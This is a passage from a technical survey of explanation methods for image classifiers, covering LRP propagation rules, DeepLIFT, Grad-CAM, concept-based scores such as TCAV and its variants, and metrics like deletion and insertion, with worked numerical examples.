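The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, its value is 0.1, and the rule assigns the two inputs 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Three variants reduce this problem.

- The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$. This number absorbs part of the relevance.
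- The gamma rule replaces each weight $w$ by $w + \gamma w^+$, where $w^+$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, so positive contributions count for more.
- The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions altogether. It is the limit of the gamma rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

| Rule | Share of the input contributing 10 | Share of the input contributing −9.9 | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
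| Basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The related alpha-beta rule distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $-\beta$, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives a theory for the z-plus rule. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and expands that function around a reference point where it is zero. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) sets out the reference point for each rule. The z-plus reference point comes from shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same proportion, until the unit's value reaches zero. Each of those inputs then changes in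 proportion to $x_i$, and the effect on the unit is proportional to $x_i w_{ij}$, which yields the z-plus shares. The reference point for the basic rule is the origin. LRP therefore uses baselines, but they are implicit in the choice of rule and can differ from unit to unit.

The 2015 paper proves that if no bias is positive, z-plus scores are never negative and sum to the output. Both biases in the example are positive, so this result does not apply, and z-plus also assigns every input a score of zero.

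### Why practitioners mix the rules

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Suppose that $R_j = x_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the class score with respect to $x_j$. An active ReLU has $x_j = z_j$, so the rule becomes

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{\text{active } j} w_{ij}\, g_j,$$

and the sum is the slope with respect to $x_i$. Inactive units have no relevance to pass on. Ancona and colleagues prove this equivalence for epsilon-LRP when every nonlinearity is a ReLU, leaving aside the small effect of epsilon itself.

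For other nonlinearities, they show that epsilon-LRP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. A sigmoid with an input of 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments, epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units.

Since epsilon-LRP follows the gradient, it also becomes noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend it for the fully connected layers and perhaps the topmost convolutions, with gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below. They argue that in a long stack of convolutions it is hard to determine whether a single pixel counts for or against a class, and that rules that favour positive contributions assign relevance to groups of pixels instead. The first layer needs another rule because gamma and z-plus assume non-negative inputs, and preprocessed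 pixel values can be negative.

Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures are empirically more faithful than any single rule, but there is no agreed mixture. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) split a network into four parts: the classification layers, and the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the hidden layers. They then search for the rules in each part that work best for pruning. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer, since it has no parameter to tune.

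### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every activation. In the backward pass, its rescale rule then replaces the slope at each nonlinearity by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{change in output}}{\text{change in input}}.$$

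In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 1) changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is −1/−3 = 1/3, although the ReLU's slope at (2, 1) is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature has a multiplier of $(-1) \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Multiplying by the changes in the features, 2 and 1, gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

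DeepLIFT attributes nothing to biases because they cancel when it takes differences from a reference. The benefit is clearest near a threshold. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.01, gradient times input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, while DeepLIFT assigns the input 0.01, the entire output.

For a single ReLU, DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients because the average slope along the straight path equals the ratio DeepLIFT uses. With several layers, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients, but Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two methods in most of their tests, and DeepLIFT needs just one backward pass. The approximation fails when a network multiplies activations together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do, and DeepLIFT also loses completeness in that case.

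The rescale rule and integrated gradients also both assign all the attribution for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input when the baseline is zero. This result is debatable, and Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately to approximate Shapley values.

### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation to visualize what the higher layers of a network respond to. The method differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass, while the earlier deconvolutional network passes a signal back if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions, and the paper reports that it produces cleaner images than the deconvolutional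 network.

Guided backpropagation loses evidence that works by switching a unit off. At (0.2, 0.2), the example's hidden unit is active, and the true gradient is 1 for both features. But the signal arriving at $h$ is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and gives both features zero.

### Equivalent networks with different maps

The previous section gave a second network that computes the same function for inputs that are never negative. There is also a third, with two ReLUs in sequence:

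- Network A: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$
- Network B: $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$
- Network C: $1 - \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) - x_2)$

The table shows the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (2, 1), with a negligible epsilon and, for methods that need one, a baseline of (0, 0).

| Method | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
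| Epsilon-LRP | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gamma-LRP, γ = 1 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Z-plus | 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The z-plus rule gives different results for A and B because the output of A gets its value of 1 from a bias, while the output of B gets it by subtracting a hidden unit with value 2 from one with value 3. Z-plus ignores the subtracted unit and passes all the relevance through the other. DeepLIFT gives a different result for C because $x_1$ passes through two ReLUs in C and $x_2$ through only one.

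*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* criticizes LRP and DeepLIFT for this failure of implementation invariance. Gradients obey the chain rule, so the intermediate steps don't affect the result, but the ratios that replace gradients in these methods do not obey it in general. Sarpong and Commey are less critical and argue that LRP with the standard rules is invariant on particular families of architecture. This is true of epsilon-LRP on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input, but not of z-plus, even on networks as small as A and B.

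Batch normalization raises the same problem in pretrained networks. After training, this layer multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. One can therefore merge it into the preceding convolution without changing the network's function. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives the new weights and bias as

$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + b_{\text{BN}}, \qquad s = \frac{w_{\text{BN}}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}},$$

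where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's stored mean and variance, $w_{\text{BN}}$ and $b_{\text{BN}}$ are the layer's learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, and normalization adds 1. In the merged layer, the positive terms are 3 and the bias of 1, so z-plus gives the first input 3/4 of the relevance. If normalization remains a separate layer, its positive terms are the convolution's output of 2 and the shift of 1, so only 2/3 of the relevance reaches the convolution, all of which goes to the first input. The basic rule gives each input the same relevance whether or not the layers are merged.

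*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed merging batch normalization layers with convolutions before running LRP, and Samek and colleagues describe this as the usual practice. When a ReLU stands between the normalization and the next convolution, merging them first requires moving the normalization past the ReLU and shifting the ReLU's threshold. Rao and colleagues found that such details of a model's formulation affect how well LRP localizes. Dense and pruned networks therefore need the same treatment before they are compared. Even then, a change in a z-plus map may reflect a difference in how the networks are implemented rather than in the functions they compute.

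### Backward rules that lose the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019; conference version 2020) identified a more serious problem with rules that keep only positive contributions: they can produce almost the same map for different classes. Suppose a network has two units per layer, and at every layer each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. An explanation of class 1 starts from (1, 0) and an explanation of class 2 from (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after four they are about (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501).

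The basic rule also allows shares of 150% and −50%, which give explanations of (8.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 8.5) after four layers. These still differ between the classes, but their large scores nearly cancel. Choosing between z-plus and the basic rule partly means choosing between this defect and the loss of class differences.

Each layer of a z-plus backward pass generally multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector onto the same line. The later layers can then change only the scale or sign of the attribution map, and people normalize the scale away before displaying the map.

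The tests used 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using an image similarity measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. The affected methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every propagation rule tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, although alpha-beta with $\alpha = 5$ converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Randomizing the network's weights from the last layer backwards, a test described in a later section, separated the methods in the same way.

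DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative relevance can influence each other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation was also insensitive to later layers, but for a different reason, since its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

Using different propagation rules in different layers helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and alpha-beta in the convolutions, the final layers could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the detail within them. In ResNet-50, global averaging sends the same signal to every position of the last convolutional layer, and mixing rules did not prevent convergence. Subtracting the map for all other classes made the results more class-specific but did not fix the underlying loss of information.

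So z-plus in every hidden layer is a poor default for explaining why a network chose one class over another. Samek and colleagues themselves call its selectivity on typical image classifiers somewhat too low. The rule is also poorly suited to detecting changes that retraining makes in a network's later layers, because the map might barely change.

Later researchers have tried to reinterpret such maps and to repair the rules. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the maps represent the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each input. If so, similar maps for two classes need not be a mistake, but they still can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tracks negative contributions by splitting a network into two streams whose difference reproduces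 the original output. Its SplitLRP method runs epsilon-LRP through both streams at once.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids a long backward pass by stopping at a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presented it as a way to explain many kinds of convolutional network, including those with fully connected layers. Let $y$ be the class score and $A^k_p$ the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$, with $P$ positions in the grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU:

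$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad M_p = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Bigr).$$

The result is a coarse grid that is stretched to the size of the image. The ReLU sets every position to zero where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it, so the map is not complete.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards information about where the gradient is large. For example, a single feature map might have two positions, each with an activation of 3. If the gradients are 1 and 0, the class score depends only on the first position, but the average is 0.5 and Grad-CAM gives 1.5 to both. If the gradients are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and Grad-CAM gives 0 to both.

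How much this matters depends on the architecture. With ResNet's averaging head, the class score is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p A^k_p .$$

Every position in map $k$ has the same gradient, $w_k/P$, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is therefore identical to gradient times activation summed over the channels, and to integrated gradients with a zero baseline. In VGG, the gradients vary across positions because the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. They also vary at earlier layers of both networks, so Grad-CAM is harder to justify away from the last layer.

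Three variants change how the maps are weighted:

- Layer-CAM keeps a separate weight for each position, equal to the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise. In both two-position examples it gives 3 and 0. It can therefore use the finer grids of earlier layers, but it ignores all negative gradients.
- Score-CAM uses no gradients. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The class score for the masked image determines the map's weight. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this takes 512 passes through the whole network.
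- Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the fraction of the class score lost as its weight. This also takes 512 passes for VGG-16, but only through the layers after the cut.

Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score for one image changes when the map's filter is deleted, as it would be in structured pruning. If either of two feature maps is enough for the full class score, both get zero weight, just as removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone has no effect in the example.

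## Concept scores and their dependence on the layer

The methods described so far score pixels, positions or feature maps. High-scoring pixels on a zebra's flank show where the evidence is, but not whether it is the stripes, the colour or the outline. Concept methods score a property that people can name, such as "striped". They usually represent the concept as a direction in one layer's activations, so the result depends on the choice of layer.

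### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV uses five steps to test whether a concept, such as stripes, affects a network's prediction of a class, such as "zebra".

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations.
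3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary, pointing towards the concept images.
4. For each image $x$ of the class, take the slope of the class score along $v$.
5. Report the share of those images for which the slope is positive.

If $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $f_{\text{explain}}$ computes the class score from there, and $X$ is the set of images of the class, then

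$$S(x) = \nabla f_{\text{explain}}\bigl(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\bigr)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}.$$

The concept images do not have to come from the training data. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept from a search engine. Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect.

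TCAV was tested against a known answer on four networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. Saliency maps were much less informative. Fifty people who looked at maps from two of the networks identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

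### Signs without magnitudes

A TCAV score depends on the sign of each slope but not its size. Suppose a step along "striped" raises the zebra score by 5 in 90 of 100 images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other 10, while a step along "grass" raises it by 0.01 in all 100. "Striped" gets 0.90 and "grass" gets 1.00, although the average effect of "striped" is about 450 times larger. Saturation can also lower a concept's TCAV score, because an image with a slope of zero, as at (2, 1) in the earlier example, is not counted as positive.

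De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, showed that the missing magnitudes matter in trained networks. They tagged between 0% and 100% of the training images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with a coloured square containing a letter, and trained a separate network on each version. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong tags, where a larger fall in accuracy meant that a network relied more on the tag. For the networks trained with tags, TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, even where the fall in accuracy showed that one mattered far more than the other.

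Their alternative, Visual-TCAV, combines a concept vector with integrated gradients:

1. Subtract the mean activations of the random images from those of the concept images, and average the result over positions. This gives one concept weight per feature map.
2. Add up the image's feature maps, multiplied by these weights, and apply a ReLU. The resulting concept map resembles Grad-CAM with concept weights in place of gradients, so it doesn't depend on the class.
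3. Apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, with zero activations as the baseline. Keep only the positive attributions, and rescale them so that their total is the rise in the class score divided by the largest rise for any class.
4. Multiply these attributions by the concept weights and the concept map, and add everything up.

Let $g_{k,p}$ be the rescaled attribution of feature map $k$ at position $p$, $\hat{v}_k$ the concept weight and $\hat{M}_p$ the concept map, the last two rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The concept's attribution is

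$$a = \sum_p \hat{M}_p \sum_k \hat{v}_k\, g_{k,p}.$$

In the tag experiment, these attributions followed the changes in accuracy. They also apply to single images. When a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

The attributions of different concepts can't be added, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" share feature maps. Discarding negative attributions hides evidence against the class, and the remaining attributions match the original total only because they are rescaled.

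De Santis and colleagues found that concept attributions usually grow with depth, although "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" at earlier layers. For the class whose score rises most, attributions sum to 1 at every layer, so growth means a larger share falls on the concept's feature maps and positions. This could be because the concept matters more or because later feature maps separate concepts more cleanly.

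### Concepts from factorized activations

TCAV and Visual-TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. CRAFT extracts concepts from the activations instead. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when shoveling snow.

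CRAFT collects the activations of many images of one class in a matrix $A$, with a row for each image and a column for each channel, and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$A \approx U V^{\top}.$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ holds the coefficients for how much of each concept an image contains. This method, non-negative matrix factorization, can only add concepts together, so it tends to find parts, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. It requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists three things CRAFT adds to earlier methods: a way to split concepts into sub-concepts, a new measure of importance, and the ability to use any attribution method to show where a concept occurs in an image.

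The measure of importance is the Sobol index. CRAFT multiplies each coefficient $u_i$ by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how the class score $y$ varies. The index for concept $i$ is

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid m_j \text{ for all } j \neq i)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

the average variance that remains when every other multiplier stays fixed, as a fraction of the total. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. Researchers have also used CRAFT to compare the concepts in dense and pruned networks, as a later section describes.

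### Concept importance as ordinary attribution

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these importance scores are attributions with the concept coefficients as the input features. If $u$ holds one image's coefficients, the class score is

$$y = f_{\text{explain}}(u V^{\top}),$$

and any attribution method can score the entries of $u$. The slope that TCAV uses is the plain gradient with respect to $u_i$. Fel and colleagues derive seven further concept scores in the same way, including versions of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

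The differences are easiest to see at the penultimate layer of a ResNet, where the class score is linear in the activations. With head weights $w$ and bias $b$,

$$y = b + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

The table gives the scores for an image with three concepts.

| Concept | Coefficient $u_i$ | Gradient $v_i \cdot w$ | Gradient times coefficient | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
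| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0.2 |

The gradient ranks B first even though the image doesn't contain it. Gradient times coefficient gives the amount each concept adds to the class score, and here it equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The Sobol index is proportional to the square of that amount, so it loses the sign and gives C a positive importance even though C lowers the class score.

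Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages outputs over random masks) are optimal at the last layer on three tests of faithfulness. One test sets coefficients to zero in order of importance and tracks the fall in the class score. In a ResNet-50, eight attribution methods did better on these tests, on average, towards the end of the network. These results are a weak reason to prefer the last layer, because only a linear function remains to be explained there. This makes the task easier, as it does when Grad-CAM explains the head alone.

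The factorization also loses information. At the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, its relative reconstruction error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for principal component analysis, which minimizes that error. The concept scores therefore explain the network's output for an approximation that can be quite far from the image's actual activations. However, the concepts varied much less between subsets of the data than the principal components did.

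### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation is closer to LRP. An ordinary LRP map sums the relevance that arrives through every unit in the layers above, which hides the contributions of individual units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduces a condition $\theta$ that selects hidden units to represent a concept. The backward pass keeps only the relevance that flows through those units and propagates it to the pixels. The result, $R(x \mid \theta)$, shows which pixels contributed to the class score through those units.

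LRP's backward pass is linear for fixed activations, so the separate maps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary map, which is not true of Visual-TCAV's concept attributions. But with z-plus and similar rules, the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found might make the maps of two channels look alike, especially if the channels are far from the input.

### Why layers give different scores

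Kim and colleagues treated differences between layers as information about the network. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, the concept "striped" influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while racial concepts had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" nearer the output. They also measured how accurately the linear classifiers separated concept images from random ones. Accuracy was high at every layer for colours but rose with depth for objects and other complex concepts.

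A difference in concept scores between two layers can have at least three causes. The later part of the network might respond differently to the concept, the concept might be harder to represent as a direction at one of the layers, or the concept vector might vary randomly. A useful correction would reduce the random variation but preserve real differences between layers.

### Variation between repeated runs

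Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied random variation at a single layer. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Experiments on image, text and tabular data were consistent with this result.

The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as the number of random images $N$ grows, because the score depends only on the sign of each image's slope. If an image's slope would be exactly zero for the ideal concept vector, the estimated slope gets closer to zero as $N$ grows but can still land on either side. If 20 of 100 images are like this and their signs flip together, the score changes by 0.2 between runs, however large $N$ is.

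Averaging over $s$ independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to $1/s$. With a fixed budget of 2,000 random images, Wenkmann and Garreau got steadier scores by dividing the images among more runs. For applications that need the vector itself, they recommend a large $N$ and the difference of means, which Visual-TCAV uses. They report that Schmalwasser and colleagues, who introduced FastCAV in 2025, found computing the difference of means about 46 times faster than fitting a classifier.

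Of the repairs in this section, averaging runs is the least likely to hide differences between layers, because it treats each layer separately. But it can't correct a vector that consistently represents the wrong thing. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that concept vectors get entangled with related concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

### Training the layers to agree

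In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) treat variation between layers as a defect to remove. Their method uses an autoencoder to compress each layer's concept vectors to a common size. It then trains a second network to bring vectors for the same concept closer together, and combines them into one global vector. A decoder for each layer turns the global vector back into a direction at that layer, which is used in the usual TCAV calculation.

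The table shows their results for "zebra" in GoogLeNet. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

| Concept | Mean, TCAV | Mean, GCAV | Spread, TCAV | Spread, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |

The reduction is large, but the method trains for it. The loss function for the last stage is a weighted sum of the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a penalty on reconstructed vectors that differ from the layers' own. The results in the table come from weighting the variance three times as heavily as the penalty. With equal weights, the spread for "striped" is 0.172, hardly less than the original 0.185. Without the terms that preserve the original vectors, the scores collapse to about 0.5 at every layer, so they agree but carry no information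 about the concept.

A low spread is therefore poor evidence that GCAV has found a better concept vector. If stripes really affect the zebra score more at some layers than at others, the variance term penalizes a correct description of the network.

An attack on the concept images provides more independent evidence. He and colleagues altered the "dotted" images to make them resemble "striped" ones at a single layer. The TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Combining layers seems to help when one layer's vector is corrupt. But this was one concept in one network, and the difference was smaller when averaged over all layers, with TCAV rising 62% and GCAV 43%.

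### Scores of zero or one at the penultimate layer

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that TCAV scores degenerate when only an affine function, a linear function plus a constant, lies between the chosen layer and the class score. For activations $a$, the class score is then $w \cdot a + b$, and its slope along the concept vector is

$$S(x) = w \cdot v.$$

The slope doesn't depend on the image, so it is positive for every image or for none, and the TCAV score is 1 or 0. An average over several runs can still fall between 0 and 1, but then it is the share of concept vectors that point the same way as the head weights and doesn't measure differences between images.

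The result applies to the pooled activations of ResNet and to the feature maps just before pooling, because averaging is linear. It does not apply to the last feature maps of VGG, because the fully connected layers that follow have ReLUs between them.

E-TCAV uses the degeneracy by calculating $w \cdot v$ once, without running any images of the class, and substituting the result for the scores at the last few layers before the head. This cut running time by 12% to 32% in most comparisons. To justify the substitution, Aslam and colleagues define the agreement between two layers as one minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. They report that agreement with the penultimate layer is mostly above 0.75 within the final block.

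The threshold is less demanding than it looks. A layer where every score is an uninformative 0.5 still has an agreement of 0.5 if every score at the penultimate layer is 0 or 1. Part of the agreement is also guaranteed for difference-of-means vectors, because the layer just before average pooling must give the same sign as the layer just after it when both use the same images. In ResNet-50, the agreement between these two layers was at least 0.955 on all four image datasets.

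Agreement varied much more across nonlinear layers. The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where stripes were the only concept tested, on several animal classes. The support vector machine is the linear classifier that TCAV traditionally uses.

| Layer, counting back from the pooled layer | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.950 |
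| Second | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| Third | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| Fourth | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| Fifth | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The penultimate layer's score cannot stand in for the scores computed at the fourth and fifth layers, whichever kind of vector is used. Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement. Their recommendation is open to the same objection as GCAV, since higher agreement might come from a worse description of the earlier layer.

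Some disagreement is certainly an artefact, though. In InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, agreement across the final pooling on a dataset of faces was 1.000 with the difference of means but only 0.420 with the support vector machine. Only an averaging step separates the two layers, so the low value must come from how that method fitted its vectors. The agreement of 0.200 in DenseNet-121 on the same dataset may have another cause. DenseNet joins each layer's output to those of earlier layers, so a vector fitted to one layer's output alone could miss most of what reaches the head.

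### Controls with known answers

Agreement between layers doesn't show whether either layer's score is right. Checking this requires a network whose correct answer is known in advance. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built such networks to test explanations of skin-cancer classifiers.

The positive controls are classifiers trained to detect one visual concept, such as the pigment network of a skin lesion. A successful method should rank that concept first. The first version of these controls failed because the training images were confounded. One classifier was trained on images with high and low scores for "blue-whitish veil", but the two groups differed more in their blood vessels and pigment network than in the veil. TCAV still ranked the veil first, because its concept images came from the same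 labels and had the same confounds.

Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed strongly in one concept and hardly at all in the other six. They trained 16 classifiers on such pairs, four for each of four concepts. TCAV identified the right concept for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 classifiers and for none of the four vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks. An alternative method, which used an image generator to vary one concept at a time and recorded the change in the classifier's output, identified the right concept for all 16 classifiers. The generator isn't a perfect reference, since varying one concept also changed others.

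The negative control was a classifier trained on melanoma labels that the researchers had shuffled at random. For TCAV, the effect of a concept is its mean score minus the mean score for random vectors. The negative-control ratio compares the largest effects:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{largest absolute effect in the shuffled-label classifier}}{\text{median of the largest absolute effects in the melanoma classifiers}}.$$

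The ratio is near 0 when the classifier with shuffled labels shows almost no concept effects, and 1 when its largest effect is as big as that of a typical melanoma classifier. Rahman and colleagues set a limit of 0.25 before the first test. TCAV's ratio was 0.65 in the middle layers, 0.90 in the last layers and 0.834 for both together.

The high ratio in the last layers is expected given the degeneracy. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, only average pooling and a linear head follow the last layer, so every run gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1. The score depends on the angle between the concept vector and the head weights, and a weak response counts as much as a strong one. The outputs of the shuffled-label classifier varied far less between images than those of the melanoma classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 2.1 to 3.4, but TCAV does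 not measure this difference. Scores in middle layers are not forced to 0 or 1, but they still depend only on the signs of the responses.

A high ratio means that a high TCAV score is weak evidence that training on the real labels made the concept important. It doesn't prove that the shuffled-label classifier was insensitive to the concepts, since a network can respond to pigmentation without having learned anything about melanoma. The ratios are also not false-positive rates, and a single negative control isn't enough to rank the methods. The generator-based method's ratio was only 0.023, but it rose to 0.47, also above the limit, after the researchers adjusted for how much each classifier's output varied.

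The ratio was far above the limit in both groups of layers, so making the layers agree would not have solved this problem. It also would not make two networks comparable, since the rank correlation of TCAV effects between classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds was only 0.318, compared with 0.883 for the generator-based method. As with saliency maps, judging how much pruning and retraining changed a network's TCAV scores therefore requires a second dense network for comparison.

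## How explanation quality is measured

Rahman and colleagues could check TCAV because they had trained classifiers whose correct answers they knew. Researchers can't do this with an ordinary pretrained network, so they judge saliency maps indirectly. They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and record how the class score changes, measure properties of the map itself, or test whether the map changes when the network does. Which attribution method comes out best often depends on the measure used, even on a single network.

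### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

Deletion, also known as pixel flipping, removes the most important pixels first:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace them in that order with a baseline value, such as black or the average colour of the dataset, a few at a time.
3. Record the class score after each step and average the results.

If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ steps, the deletion score and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) are

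$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} F(x_k), \qquad \text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[F(x) - F(x_k)\bigr] = F(x) - \text{Deletion}.$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high AOPC. For a given image and network, the two scores always rank methods in the same order if they use the same steps and baseline.

Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high average score is good. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that a complete insertion run passes through the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the least important pixels first.

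These three measures use only the order in which an attribution ranks the pixels. In the example function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (2, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0 only when both features are removed, so deletion is 1/2 and insertion is 1 for either order. The attributions (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) therefore get the same scores.

### Why removal creates unfamiliar images

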